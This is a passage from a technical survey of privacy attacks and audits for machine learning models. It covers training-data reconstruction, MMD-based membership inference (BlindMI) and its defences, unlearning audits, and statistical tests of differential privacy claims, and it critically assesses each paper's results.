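An attacker can remove many of these false solutions by searching only among weighted sums of the first layer's weight vectors. Tansley and colleagues use a similar restriction based on the changes in those vectors. The weighted sums include no multiple of h, but they include the training records on the margin, as long as the neurons respond to sufficiently different subsets of those records. This restriction requires no knowledge of what the data look like, but it would fail if the training set really consisted of pairs x ± t·h.

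Two further constructions stay inside the region where every neuron keeps its on or off state. One splits a record in any direction, as with {0.5, 0.5} and {0.4, 0.6}. The other merges two records with the same label in the same region into their weighted average, so a blend of two training images can be an exact solution.

Trained networks satisfy the margin equation only approximately. Let ε be the size of the error, and let γ be a number that no record's inner product with the splitting direction exceeds in size. *No Prior, No Leakage* proves that one can split a record x without increasing the error, and without any neuron switching, up to a distance of at least

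the smallest value over j of |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| / (ε + γ|vⱼ|Σλᵢ),

where vⱼ is the output weight of neuron j, provided that the predicted class stays the same. As training continues, ε shrinks and this distance grows, and from this the paper concludes that networks trained for longer are less susceptible to the attack.

The bound shows only how far away equally good solutions can be, not whether a search will end at one of them, and none of the paper's experiments varied the length of training. Less training also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the true records then fit the equation less well. Loo and colleagues did find that early stopping helped their attack, but it uses a different equation that does not require convergence.

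### What prior knowledge adds

The experiments in *No Prior, No Leakage* varied what the attacker knew about the range of the data. In the first, a ReLU network of width 1,000 learned to classify 500 random points on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions. The attacker's candidates started on spheres of various radii. Even the five best candidates ended up further from the training set when the starting radius was further from 1, although the final loss was between 330 and 332 in every run. An attacker therefore could not have used the loss to choose between the runs. But a loss of 330 is far from zero, so these runs did not reach the exact solutions that the theorems describe.

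The second experiment used the three-layer CIFAR-10 network from the 2022 attack. Adding a constant to every pixel of the training data has the same effect as adjusting the biases of the first layer, so the researchers could simulate shifted data without retraining the network. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions vaguely resembled a few training images and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

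*No Prior, No Leakage* suggests shifting the training data by a secret amount as a defence. This would be hard in practice because people who run a released model need to know how to scale its inputs. Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024), in *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, object that an attacker might extract the missing knowledge from the model, and *No Prior, No Leakage* concedes that this is possible.

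Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove that the margin equation can reveal records without any prior when the records are single numbers and the network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They assume that the network is a local optimum of the margin problem and that at least one neuron is on for every training record. An attacker can then construct a finite list of numbers, at least a fixed fraction of which are training records. That fraction does not depend on the size of the training set or the width of the network. The far-away solutions do not exist here because no direction is perpendicular to a nonzero number. The proof also uses the condition that the records lie on the margin, which the 2022 attack ignores. This condition excludes many of the nearby splits, because moving a record along a line usually changes the network's output.

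Even a weak prior can exclude many solutions. If a corner pixel is black in every digit, then one of the candidates x + t·h and x − t·h has a negative pixel value there, and the penalty for values outside the allowed range excludes it. The penalty excludes fewer candidates for photographs, because most of their pixel values can increase or decrease without leaving that range.

### Where the theorems disagree

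The positive and negative results are consistent because they make different assumptions:

| Result | Features | Candidates | Allowed records | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues, analytic neurons | 2N(d + 1) + 1 random neurons | at most N | anywhere | only the training set fits |
| Amir and colleagues, ReLU | any finite number of neurons | two or more | any open region | some datasets are indistinguishable |
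| Iurada and colleagues | many more than dN random neurons | exactly N | length √d | every candidate is near a record |
| *Data Reconstruction*, α = 3 | gradients, width at least d(d + 1)/2 | linearly independent | length 1 | only the training set fits |
| *No Prior, No Leakage* | gradients of a ReLU classifier, any width | up to 2N | anywhere | some solutions are arbitrarily far away |

Spare candidates contribute most to this ambiguity. The far-away solutions use two candidates for each record they replace, and both the 2022 attack and Loo and colleagues' attack allow 2N candidates. With exactly N candidates, a ReLU network can still confuse datasets if two records are in the same region, because moving them in opposite directions can leave the discrepancy at zero. Two records are unlikely to share a region in a wide network with few records.

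Loo and colleagues' theorem fixes the length of the records, which excludes the simple splits because x + t·h and x − t·h are both longer than x. But a finite ReLU network's solution may still not be unique if weights can be negative. Take a record on a circle and three candidates at small angles −t, t and 2t from it. If their weights are about 1/3, 1 and −1/3 times the record's own weight, their weighted sum equals the record's, and so does their embedding if they are all in the record's region. However, these wrong candidates are very close to the record, so they offer little privacy.

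The far-away solutions also require first-layer weights that are sums of training records, which happens only if training has overwhelmed the random starting values. In the wide networks that Loo and colleagues attack, the weights stay close to their random starting values, which are not perpendicular to h, so moving a candidate far along h switches many neurons on or off and raises the loss. *No Prior, No Leakage* therefore does not apply to attacks that match the change in the parameters of such networks.

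### When the search fails

A wrong reconstruction may also come from a search that got stuck, rather than from an equation that does not single out the true records. A researcher who has the training data can distinguish these causes by comparing the final loss with the loss of the true records. A higher final loss means the search failed, while an equal or lower one means the equation does not single out the true records. In Iurada and colleagues' runs below the threshold, the loss was zero, so the search was not the problem. An attacker without the data cannot make this comparison, although a loss well above zero is a warning sign that the search got stuck.

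The reconstruction loss has many places where gradient descent stalls. *Data Reconstruction* proposes a remedy called sample splitting. Suppose the training set is {−1, 1}, the features are (1, 2x, x²), and the attacker has one candidate at 0 with weight 2. The target is (2, 0, 2) and the candidate gives (2, 0, 0), so the loss is 4. Moving the candidate to t raises the loss to 4 + 8t² + 4t⁴, and changing its weight also raises it, so the search is stuck at the average of the two records. If the attacker splits the candidate into two, at −t and t, each with weight 1, the loss becomes 4(1 − t²)². This decreases as t grows from 0 and reaches zero at t = 1, where the candidates are the training set.

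The method alternates gradient descent with a search, for each candidate, for a direction in which splitting it would lower the loss. If there is one, the method splits the candidate along that direction into two halves of equal weight. *Data Reconstruction* proves that, if the loss has bounded third derivatives, this procedure reaches a point where the gradient is small and the loss does not curve sharply downwards in any direction. The loss at that point may still be far above zero.

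The paper tested sample splitting on three existing attacks. With Loo and colleagues' attack on networks trained on 100 images, the comparison used 25 images that the attack recovered reasonably well with or without splitting. Splitting improved 21 of the 25 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among all the CIFAR-10 images, it made little difference to those the attack had recovered badly. With the 2022 attack on 500 images, the loss fell steadily while the reconstructions first improved and then got worse. Splitting made them improve again, but getting stuck is not the only problem with a search that moves away from the training data while its loss falls. The network probably satisfied the margin equation only roughly, so the true records were not the best solution.

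Iurada and colleagues list two questions about their loss as open, even in the random-feature model. Nobody has proved that every solution with zero loss is a reordering of the training set, or that gradient descent finds such a solution.

False solutions are most troublesome when they look real. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) found in experiments with small networks that the reconstructions depend heavily on the images the search starts from. Random starting images can lead to reconstructions that look like valid training samples but were never in the training set. The researchers conclude that an attacker who reconstructs natural images cannot tell which ones the model was trained on.

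## Membership inference with distances between groups of records

The attacks so far need a model's parameters. Many attackers can only send a record to a classifier and read its confidence vector, which lists the probability it gives each class. They can still learn about the training set, because classifiers tend to be more confident on their training records (members) than on other records (non-members). The confidence vectors of the two groups therefore have different distributions, and an MMD can measure the difference. The feature map φ now acts on confidence vectors instead of records, and the weights in each group sum to one.

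The size of the gap limits how well any attack can do. In *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) define a model's vulnerability V as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate of the best possible attack. They prove that V equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of outputs, which is half the total variation as defined earlier.

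With a Gaussian kernel, V is at least MMD/√2. Removing the part that the two distributions have in common leaves a share V of each, and the MMD is V times the distance between the normalised remainders, which is at most √2. An MMD of 0.3, for example, means that some attack has a true positive rate at least 21 percentage points above its false positive rate. A small MMD does not imply a small V, because the distributions may differ on a scale that the kernel smooths out.

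### An attack that moves one record at a time

Many membership attacks use shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to learn what a model's outputs look like for members. They work poorly when the shadow models differ too much from the real one. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons*, avoid shadow models with an attack called BlindMI. The attacker needs neither the true labels of the records nor the model's architecture, and proceeds as follows:

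1. Make about 20 records that are almost certainly not in the training set, for example by running an edge-detecting filter over some images.
2. Query the model with these records and with a batch of 20 records to be tested. Keep the three highest probabilities from each answer, in order.
3. Compute the MMD between the batch and the non-members, using a Gaussian kernel.
4. For each record in the batch, compute what the MMD would be if that record moved to the non-members. If the MMD would not fall, label the record a non-member.
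5. Remove the records labelled as non-members from the batch, and repeat steps 3 to 5 until no record's move would raise the MMD. Label the remaining records as members.

Suppose each answer is a single probability and φ(x) = x. The made-up non-members have probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and the batch has 0.6 and 0.9. The distance between the averages is 0.2. Moving the batch's 0.6 record to the non-members raises the distance to 0.33, so the attack labels that record a non-member. Moving the 0.9 record instead lowers the distance to 0.07, so the attack keeps it in the batch as a member.

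For large groups of equal size, this rule amounts to a threshold on the witness function, which is a record's average similarity to the batch minus its average similarity to the non-members. The attack labels a record a non-member if its witness value is below the midpoint between the two groups' average values. In small groups, an extra term in the squared distance makes the attack slightly more likely to label a record a non-member.

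Hui and colleagues tested BlindMI on eight datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members. They report precision (the share of records labelled "member" that are members), recall (the true positive rate) and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. The false positive rates below follow from their average precision and recall:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
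|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records, 2 classes) | 50.0% | 90.4% | 64.2% | 90% |
| Purchase-50 (shopping records, 50 classes) | 66.0% | 95.2% | 78.0% | 49% |
| Texas (hospital stays, 100 classes) | 76.1% | 97.4% | 85.5% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 90.7% | 97.4% | 93.9% | 10% |
| Birds-200 (photographs, 200 classes) | 95.5% | 98.2% | 96.8% | 5% |

An attacker who always answers "member" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 66.7%. On Adult, BlindMI's F1 score was more than 20 points higher than that of any earlier attack that works without labels, but it was below 66.7%, and the attack did not distinguish members from non-members at all. The attack did well on models with many classes, which tend to fit their training data more closely.

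Most of the information about membership is in the average probabilities. With a linear kernel, which compares only these averages, the F1 score was 87.9% on CIFAR-100 and 75.8% on Purchase-50. The Gaussian kernel raised these scores by 6 and 2 points, respectively.

The number of made-up non-members hardly matters. On a set of retina images, increasing it from 20 to 10,000 raised the F1 score from 77.7% to 78.7%. The quality of the made-up non-members matters somewhat more, as the F1 score fell to about 75.5% when they were images of random pixels. The model's outputs for these images were further from its outputs for real non-members than its outputs for the training images were.

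The attack does not check whether a batch contains any members. Suppose both records in the batch are non-members, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.65, and the made-up non-members are again 0.5 and 0.6. The distance is 0.05, purely by chance. Moving the 0.65 record to the made-up non-members lowers the distance to 0.03, so the attack labels that record a member. A permutation test on the whole batch would show whether the distance was above the noise floor, although with 20 records it would detect only large differences. It would also detect differences unrelated to membership, such as the effect of the edge filter.

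False alarms matter more when members are rare, as they usually are outside experiments. With 39 non-members for every member of the CIFAR-100 training set, BlindMI had an F1 score of 57.5%, while earlier attacks scored below 30%. If BlindMI still found nearly every member at that ratio, about 60% of the records it labelled "member" were false alarms.

### MMD as a penalty during training

If a model's owner returns only the predicted class, without probabilities, BlindMI's comparison no longer works, but an attacker can still answer "member" whenever the prediction is correct. Li, Li and Ribeiro (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models*, call this the baseline attack. They measure an attack by its advantage, which is its accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members minus 50%. The baseline attack's advantage is half the generalisation gap, the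 difference between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. In their experiments, the best attack's advantage was between half the gap and the whole gap.

They therefore try to close the gap by making the model's outputs on training data look like its outputs on new data. The developer sets aside validation records v₁ to v_m, which the model does not learn to classify, and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

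c · ‖(1/n) Σ φ(F(xᵢ)) − (1/m) Σ φ(F(vⱼ))‖.

Here F(x) is the confidence vector for record x, the xᵢ are a batch of training records, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The norm is the MMD between the two sets of outputs, again with a Gaussian kernel.

Each comparison uses training and validation records of the same class. Otherwise, the two batches could match overall while the outputs for one class differed. The gradient of the penalty comes only from the training records, so the penalty moves their outputs towards those of the validation records. If the validation outputs moved too, the model might fit the validation records, and they would stop resembling new data. Attacks on the validation records had an advantage below 1%.

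The penalty alone made the models less accurate, so Li and colleagues combined it with mix-up training, in which the model learns from blends of two records with correspondingly blended labels. These are averages over five network designs, each trained on 10,000 images:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 best advantage | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 best advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
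| None | 77.5% | 15.8% | 36.6% | 31.8% |
| Mix-up | 79.9% | 12.4% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| MMD penalty | 72.6% | 10.4% | 28.4% | 21.4% |
| Both | 77.5% | 8.8% | 36.5% | 13.3% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 7.3% for the combined defence on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minimal, which is true compared with no defence. But a developer can use mix-up alone, and adding the penalty to it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.6 on CIFAR-100. The validation set was also as large as the training set, so a developer with a fixed amount of data would have to hold out half of it. Training on that half too would probably have improved accuracy.

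Mix-up lowered accuracy sharply on shopping records, whose entries are all 0 or 1, perhaps because blends of such records are unrealistic. On these records, the MMD penalty alone cut the best advantage from 14.2% to 8.9% and lowered accuracy by one point. The protection also varied a lot between network designs. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, both defences together only reduced the best advantage from 41.1% to 30.0%.

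### Records that an average gap hides

The penalty may do little to protect a few unusual records. Suppose that 1% of the members get confidence vectors that no non-member gets, and the other 99% are distributed exactly like non-members. An attacker who sees one of the unusual vectors can be certain that the record is a member. Yet the squared MMD is at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002. If an average pair of vectors has a kernel value of 0.5, the squared MMD between two batches of 128 records is about 0.008 through chance alone. That is about 40 times as much, so the exposed records have almost no effect on the penalty.

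Even an MMD of zero may not protect individual records. Suppose a model gives unusual records a confidence of 0.9 if they are members and 0.5 if they are not, and gives ordinary records 0.5 if they are members and 0.9 if they are not. If half the members and half the non-members are unusual, the overall distributions for members and non-members are the same, but an attacker who can tell unusual records from ordinary ones can identify every member. Kulynych and colleagues prove that knowing which subgroup a record belongs to never lowers the vulnerability and may raise it. Li and colleagues match distributions within each class, which deals with grouping by class but not with other groupings, such as age or a rare diagnosis.

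In simulations with two subgroups, Kulynych and colleagues found that the smaller one was more vulnerable, and that its disadvantage grew as its share of the training data shrank. This is difficult to measure because chance alone can make a small group look vulnerable. They tested a popular attack that uses the training data to choose the best loss threshold. On models whose outputs did not depend on their training data, the attack still gave a vulnerability estimate of about 4% for a subgroup of 50 records.

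Li and colleagues tested seven attacks, two of which give some evidence on individual records. One applies a single loss threshold to all records. The other trains shadow models with and without a particular record, and checks which group's outputs are closer to the real model's output on that record. On CIFAR-10, the combined defence cut the advantage of the single threshold from 15.8% to 5.6%, but that of the per-record attack only from 11.1% to 8.8%. On CIFAR-100, the advantage of the single threshold fell from 31.5% to 11.2%, and that of the per-record attack from 21.1% to 13.3%. The per-record attack was weaker than the single threshold without the defence, but the strongest of all seven with it. This is what one would expect from a defence that matches distributions but leaves much of the effect on individual records in place.

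BlindMI came out at about the same time, and Hui and colleagues ran it against their own implementation of the combined defence on CIFAR-100. BlindMI had a higher F1 score than every other attack they tried, at every strength of the penalty. They conclude that it breaks this and other defences because its F1 score stays reasonable, for example above 60%, but this is weak evidence, since always answering "member" scores 66.7%. The per-record results are a better reason to doubt the defence.

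### Testing a whole group at once

For some purposes, it is enough to know whether a group of records was in the training data, which is much easier to infer than the membership of a single record. Suppose a model's confidence is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2, and averages 0.85 for members and 0.80 for non-members. The best attack on one record has a true positive rate only 10 percentage points above its false positive rate. If the attacker instead averages the confidence over 400 records that are either all members or all non-members, the standard deviation of the average is 0.01, and the difference between the two rates is about 99 points.

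A natural use of group-level membership inference is auditing machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of some training records without retraining the model from scratch. The auditor knows which records the model should have forgotten. A model retrained without them is the best reference for comparison, but an audit that requires retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, tested MMD for inferring whether a group of records was used in training. They trained networks from scratch on part of CIFAR-10, so the true status of every record was known. They then compared the model's outputs on each group with its outputs on one reference group of members and one of non-members, and classified the group according to the closer reference. With groups of 400 records, the F1 score was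 between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on how much data had been left out of training. With 2,000 records, it was between 0.87 and 0.89. The Wasserstein distance did better, scoring 0.52 to 0.72 with 400 records and 0.94 to 0.99 with 2,000.

The paper's own method did best, with 0.86 to 0.88 for groups of 400 records and 0.97 to 1.00 for groups of 2,000. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. HSIC is the squared MMD between the distribution of actual pairs and the distribution of pairs whose two elements are drawn independently. The method splits the group into two random halves, pairs their records at random 200 times, and computes the HSIC of the model's outputs for each pairing. It then checks which reference group's 200 values are closer to these.

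Zhang and colleagues explain the result by dependence between training records, which arises because they all shaped the same parameters. There is a simpler explanation. For a Gaussian kernel, the average HSIC over random pairings of two halves with h records each is about

(1 − κ₁)(1 − κ₂)/h,

where κ₁ and κ₂ are the average kernel values within each half. The average therefore depends only on how spread out the outputs in each half are. Training records probably have more spread-out outputs because the classifier has learned to separate them by class. If so, the method is still a useful test of membership, but it does not detect dependence between records.

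The group test detected a failure of unlearning that an ordinary membership attack missed. Zhang and colleagues applied four unlearning algorithms to a CIFAR-10 classifier and ran the ordinary attack on the forgotten records. Its success rate was about 0.3 for three of the algorithms and for a retrained model, which suggests that all three had worked. The group test gave a similar result for one of them, which trains on random labels, and classed 84% of the forgotten groups as non-members. For another, called Unroll, it classed only 3% as non-members. For the retrained model it classed 87% as non-members, so it misclassified 13% of the groups that the model had never trained on. The test also depends on good reference groups. One randomly chosen pair was unusable because the members did not score higher than the non-members.

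### Estimating how much a model has forgotten

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a percentage. They argue that a failed membership attack does not show that a model has forgotten a record, because the attack may simply be weak. Their method, statistical membership inference, treats the model's features for the forgotten records as a mixture of the features for members and non-members, and estimates the share ρ that looks like non-members. The basic version, SMI, finds the ρ that best explains the covariances of the features. Only the second version, SMI-M, uses MMD. It chooses the ρ between 0 and 1 that minimises

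‖μ_forgotten − (1 − ρ)μ_members − ρμ_non-members‖.

The solution is a projection onto the line between the two reference embeddings:

ρ = ⟨μ_forgotten − μ_members, μ_non-members − μ_members⟩ / ‖μ_non-members − μ_members‖²,

cut off at 0 and 1. If the only feature is the model's confidence, and it averages 0.9 for members, 0.6 for non-members and 0.7 for the forgotten records, then ρ is 0.2/0.3, or 67%.

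Sun and colleagues tested both versions on models retrained without 5% or 10% of the data, for which the correct estimate is 100%. SMI-M's estimates were between 90% and 94%. Part of the shortfall arises because estimates are capped at 1, so sampling errors can only lower them. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, SMI-M gave 94.0%, SMI gave 83.5%, and LiRA, a strong per-record attack that compares the model with many shadow models, gave 87.4%. Because the correct estimate was 100% in every test, a method that overestimates forgetting would also score well. SMI-M needs much less computation than LiRA. One SMI-M audit took about 4 seconds, while training a single shadow model took about 41 minutes.

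The estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth. On CIFAR-100 with 5% of the data removed, SMI-M gave 89.8% with the median heuristic, 77.7% with half that bandwidth and 24.4% with a quarter of it. The formula for ρ shows why a narrow kernel fails. If every record is similar only to itself, all the inner products between different groups are zero, and with the biased estimate ρ becomes

number of non-members / (number of members + number of non-members).

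This depends only on the sizes of the reference groups, not on the forgotten records. A linear kernel gave 86.7%, so comparing the average features was enough to achieve most of the performance.

On the same task, SMI-M gave 76.3%, 63.0% and 32.5% for three unlearning algorithms, compared with 89.8% for retraining. Sun and colleagues say that an audit needs at least 20 forgotten records per class. They also found that someone can forge unlearning with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a model. In that case ρ was far above 10 before the cut-off, so an auditor could detect the forgery by checking that value.

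A group estimate is of limited use to someone who has asked a company to delete a single record. A ρ of 90% could mean that the model has lost most of what it learned from every record, or that it has lost everything it learned from nine records in ten and still retains what it learned from the tenth.

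## Testing differential privacy claims with maximum mean discrepancy

An auditor cannot tell from one trained model whether the procedure that trained it is differentially private, because the guarantee concerns the distribution of the procedure's outputs over many runs. To check a claim, the auditor picks two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, runs the procedure many times on each, and compares the two collections of outputs, which may be published averages, noisy gradients or whole models. This is a two-sample problem, but the auditor must test whether the two output distributions, P and Q, differ by more than the claimed ε and δ allow, rather than whether they differ at all.

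### The largest MMD a private procedure can have

Take any set S of outputs, and let p and q be its probabilities under P and Q. If the claim is true, then

p ≤ e^ε · q + δ.

The inequality also holds with the datasets swapped, and for the outputs outside S:

1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p) + δ.

Adding the two and solving for p − q gives

p − q ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

This is true of every S, so the right-hand side also limits V, the halved total variation that bounds membership attacks. As before, the MMD is at most √2 · V if all kernel values lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

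MMD(P, Q) ≤ τ, where τ = √2 · (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

This limit comes from *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* by González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), who thank an anonymous reviewer for suggesting the step through total variation.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0, V is at most 0.46 and the MMD at most 0.65. Suppose the record is a yes-or-no answer, and the procedure publishes the true answer with a probability of about 73% and the opposite answer otherwise. The ratio of the two probabilities is e, so ε is exactly 1. If the kernel value between "yes" and "no" is zero, the MMD reaches its limit of 0.65.

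An auditor who is confident that the MMD is above 0.65 has refuted the claim that ε = 1. A smaller MMD doesn't confirm the claim, partly because the MMD depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth equals the distance between the two answers, the same procedure has an MMD of only 0.41. Even if the procedure published the true answer 86% of the time, which would make the real ε about 1.8, its MMD with this kernel would still be below 0.65.

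### Testing with a fixed number of runs

*DP-Auditorium* (Kong, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google software library that splits an audit into two jobs. A dataset finder proposes pairs of datasets that differ in one record, by trying a grid of values, searching at random, or using earlier results to predict which pair's outputs will differ most. A tester then runs the audited procedure on each pair and checks whether the outputs differ more than the privacy claim allows. The library has testers for several measures of distance, and Kong and colleagues found that none was best at detecting every fault.

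The MMD tester takes a fixed number of outputs, computes a confidence interval for the squared MMD, and rejects the claim if the lower end of the interval is above the square of a threshold. The original threshold was e^ε − 1 + (1 + e^(−ε))δ, which is looser than τ:

| Claimed ε (δ = 0) | Original threshold | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0071 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.65 |
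| 3 | 19.1 | 1.28 |

The MMD cannot exceed √2 (about 1.41), so the tester could never reject a claim with ε above 0.88 under the original threshold, even for a procedure that published the data outright.

An audit's confidence level limits how often it wrongly reports a violation in a private procedure, but not how often it misses a faulty one. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) are therefore too generous in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* when they write that an audit that finds no violation can assure programmers and clients, at some level of confidence, that the guarantee holds. Kong and colleagues treat a pass as no evidence for the claim, and note that a test able to confirm pure differential privacy (δ = 0) would need exponentially many samples. They also mention models that developers declared private with ε = 0.001 but had trained without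 any privacy protection.

### Betting against the claim

An auditor who fixes the number of runs in advance may choose too few to find a violation, or do far more than necessary. Repeating a permutation test after every new batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 adds another chance of a false alarm with each repetition. González and colleagues propose a test that the auditor can stop at any time.

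The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim, as follows:

1. Choose a function f of length at most one in the kernel's Hilbert space, as a guess at the witness function, and a bet b between 0 and 1/(4 + 2τ).
2. Run the procedure once on each dataset, obtaining the outputs x and y.
3. Multiply the stake by 1 + b · (f(x) − f(y) − τ).
4. If the stake has reached 20, reject the claim at the 5% level.
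5. Otherwise, move f slightly in the direction φ(x) − φ(y), shorten it if its length exceeds one, adjust b in the light of the results so far, and return to step 2.

If the claim is true, f(x) − f(y) averages at most the MMD, which is at most τ. The multiplier in step 3 then averages at most 1, so the auditor is playing a game that is fair at best. A gambler who starts such a game with 1 and stops on reaching 20 has an average final stake of at most 1, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. It requires that the stake never becomes negative, which the limit on b ensures, and that the auditor chooses f and b before seeing the outputs they apply to.

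If the claim is false, the stake tends to grow exponentially. For example, if the claimed ε is 0.01 and every pair of outputs has f(x) − f(y) = 0.5, then with the largest allowed bet the stake grows by 12% at each step and reaches 20 after 26 steps. In general, the expected number of steps is roughly proportional to 1/(MMD − τ)², apart from logarithmic factors. The auditor does not need to know the MMD in advance, because the test stops sooner when the violation is larger.

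### How many outputs the sequential test needed

González and colleagues first tried the test on procedures that publish an average with random noise. Adding or removing a record changes the number of records, so a private procedure must hide that number too. The correct versions use a noisy count both to calculate the average and to set the amount of noise. One kind of faulty version uses the exact count for both, and another uses it only to calculate the average.

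The two datasets were {0} and {0, 1}. With Laplace noise and ε = 0.01, using each dataset's exact count makes the noise twice as wide for the first as for the second. An output between −139 and 139 then has a probability of 50% for the first dataset and 75% for the second, but ε = 0.01 allows a difference of at most half a percentage point.

The test used a Gaussian kernel, with a bandwidth set by the median heuristic from 20 outputs that it did not use again. Over 20 repetitions, it never rejected a correct procedure. It detected the faulty ones at these rates, with the average number of samples counted only where it found a violation:

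| Noise | Exact count used for | Detected, ε = 0.01 | Samples | Detected, ε = 0.1 | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | average and noise | 100% | 264 | 100% | 562 |
| Gaussian | average only | 85% | 1,139 | 5% | 4,776 |
| Laplace | average and noise | 100% | 331 | 100% | 920 |
| Laplace | average only | 100% | 192 | 95% | 770 |

A variant that chooses its bets differently needed 106 and 54 samples to detect the two Laplace faults at ε = 0.01. DP-Auditorium's MMD tester missed both "average only" faults at that ε with 500,000 samples.

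Stopping early explains only part of this improvement. When González and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time on the Gaussian procedures, the bandwidth mattered just as much. With a bandwidth of 1, neither the old test nor the sequential one ever found the fault in the procedure that used the exact count for both. With the median heuristic, both tests found it in all ten runs. The noise in these procedures is hundreds of units wide, so a kernel with a bandwidth of 1 treats almost all outputs as unlike each other. The old test found the other fault in 50% of runs with a bandwidth of 1 and in 10% with the median heuristic, while the sequential test found it in every run with either bandwidth. Replacing the original threshold with τ changed none of these rates, because the two thresholds are close when ε is small.

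Training a model privately takes far more computation than publishing an average, so a test that needs hundreds of trained models is rarely practical. González and colleagues therefore audited the individual training steps. At each step, they computed the noisy gradient with and without a canary, an artificial gradient with a single nonzero entry, and measured how strongly each result pointed in the canary's direction. The two measurements have the same noise, but are centred on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it. For a non-private implementation, the test rejected ε = 0.01 after 60 observations on average and ε = 0.1 after 75. By testing many values of ε in parallel, they also obtained a lower bound on the true value. This bound reached 0.43 after 250 observations and 0.59 after 2,500.

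These bounds apply to a single step, not to the finished model, and the audit requires inserting canaries into the training code. Annamalai and colleagues call for audits that are efficient, tight (the estimated ε is close to the proven one) and end-to-end (the implementation is tested without such changes). They warn that an audit that heavily modifies the implementation may miss many bugs, and conclude that nobody has yet achieved all three properties for realistic private training.

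The MMD also works poorly for large values of ε. As ε grows, τ approaches √2, and the MMD of even a badly faulty procedure can exceed it only slightly. González and colleagues found that their lower bound rose very slowly for a procedure whose real ε was about 3. A wide bandwidth makes the problem worse. In the yes-or-no example with the bandwidth equal to the distance between the answers, a procedure that always publishes the truth has an MMD of 0.89. An audit could use that value to refute claims only up to ε ≈ 1.5, although the procedure does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. For the census release, with ε = 19.61, τ differs from √2 by less than one part in a hundred million, so no realistic MMD audit could refute the claim.

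### Violations confined to rare outputs

Differential privacy limits the ratio of two probabilities, while the MMD depends on their difference. Suppose a procedure publishes a person's full record once in every thousand runs, and otherwise produces outputs that do not depend on that person. If δ = 0.00001, the probability of publishing the record is 100 times δ. But the total variation distance V is only 0.001, so the MMD is at most 0.0014, and more runs will not raise it above the threshold of 0.65 for ε = 1. Counting how often the record appears would reveal the violation. In 100,000 runs on each dataset, it would appear about 100 times with the person's data and never without it, which is enough to refute the claim.

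The hockey-stick divergence measures violations directly. It is the largest value of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S) over all sets S, and a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when this value is at most δ for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, in both directions. The best S contains the outputs that are more than e^ε times as likely under P as under Q. To estimate this set, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* uses a kernel method to estimate the ratio of the two densities from some of the outputs. On the remaining outputs, it computes the share of P's that fall in the estimated set minus e^ε times the share of Q's.

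The paper tested six faulty procedures, with δ = 0. Four were versions of the sparse vector technique, which answers a series of questions about whether a count exceeds a threshold, and two published noisy averages. These are the detection rates at the 5% level, next to those of DP-Auditorium's own hockey-stick tester:

| Faulty procedure | Kernel test, 500 samples | DP-Auditorium, 500 | Kernel test, 5,000 | DP-Auditorium, 5,000 |
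|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse vector 3 | 9.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Sparse vector 4 | 7.0% | 0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Sparse vector 5 | 78.5% | 0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| Sparse vector 6 | 8.5% | 0% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Average 1 | 97.0% | 76.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Average 2 | 100% | 7.1% | 100% | 71.7% |

The kernel test was clearly better on sparse vector 5 and on the averages. Its rates of 7% to 9.5% are barely above the 5% expected by chance. Its permutation method guarantees a 5% false alarm rate only when P and Q are equal. A private procedure with ε above zero may have unequal output distributions, which shuffled outputs do not reproduce, so the false alarm rate could be higher. All six procedures in the table are faulty, so the results cannot show whether it is. The sequential MMD test avoids this problem because its guarantee covers every procedure that satisfies the privacy claim.

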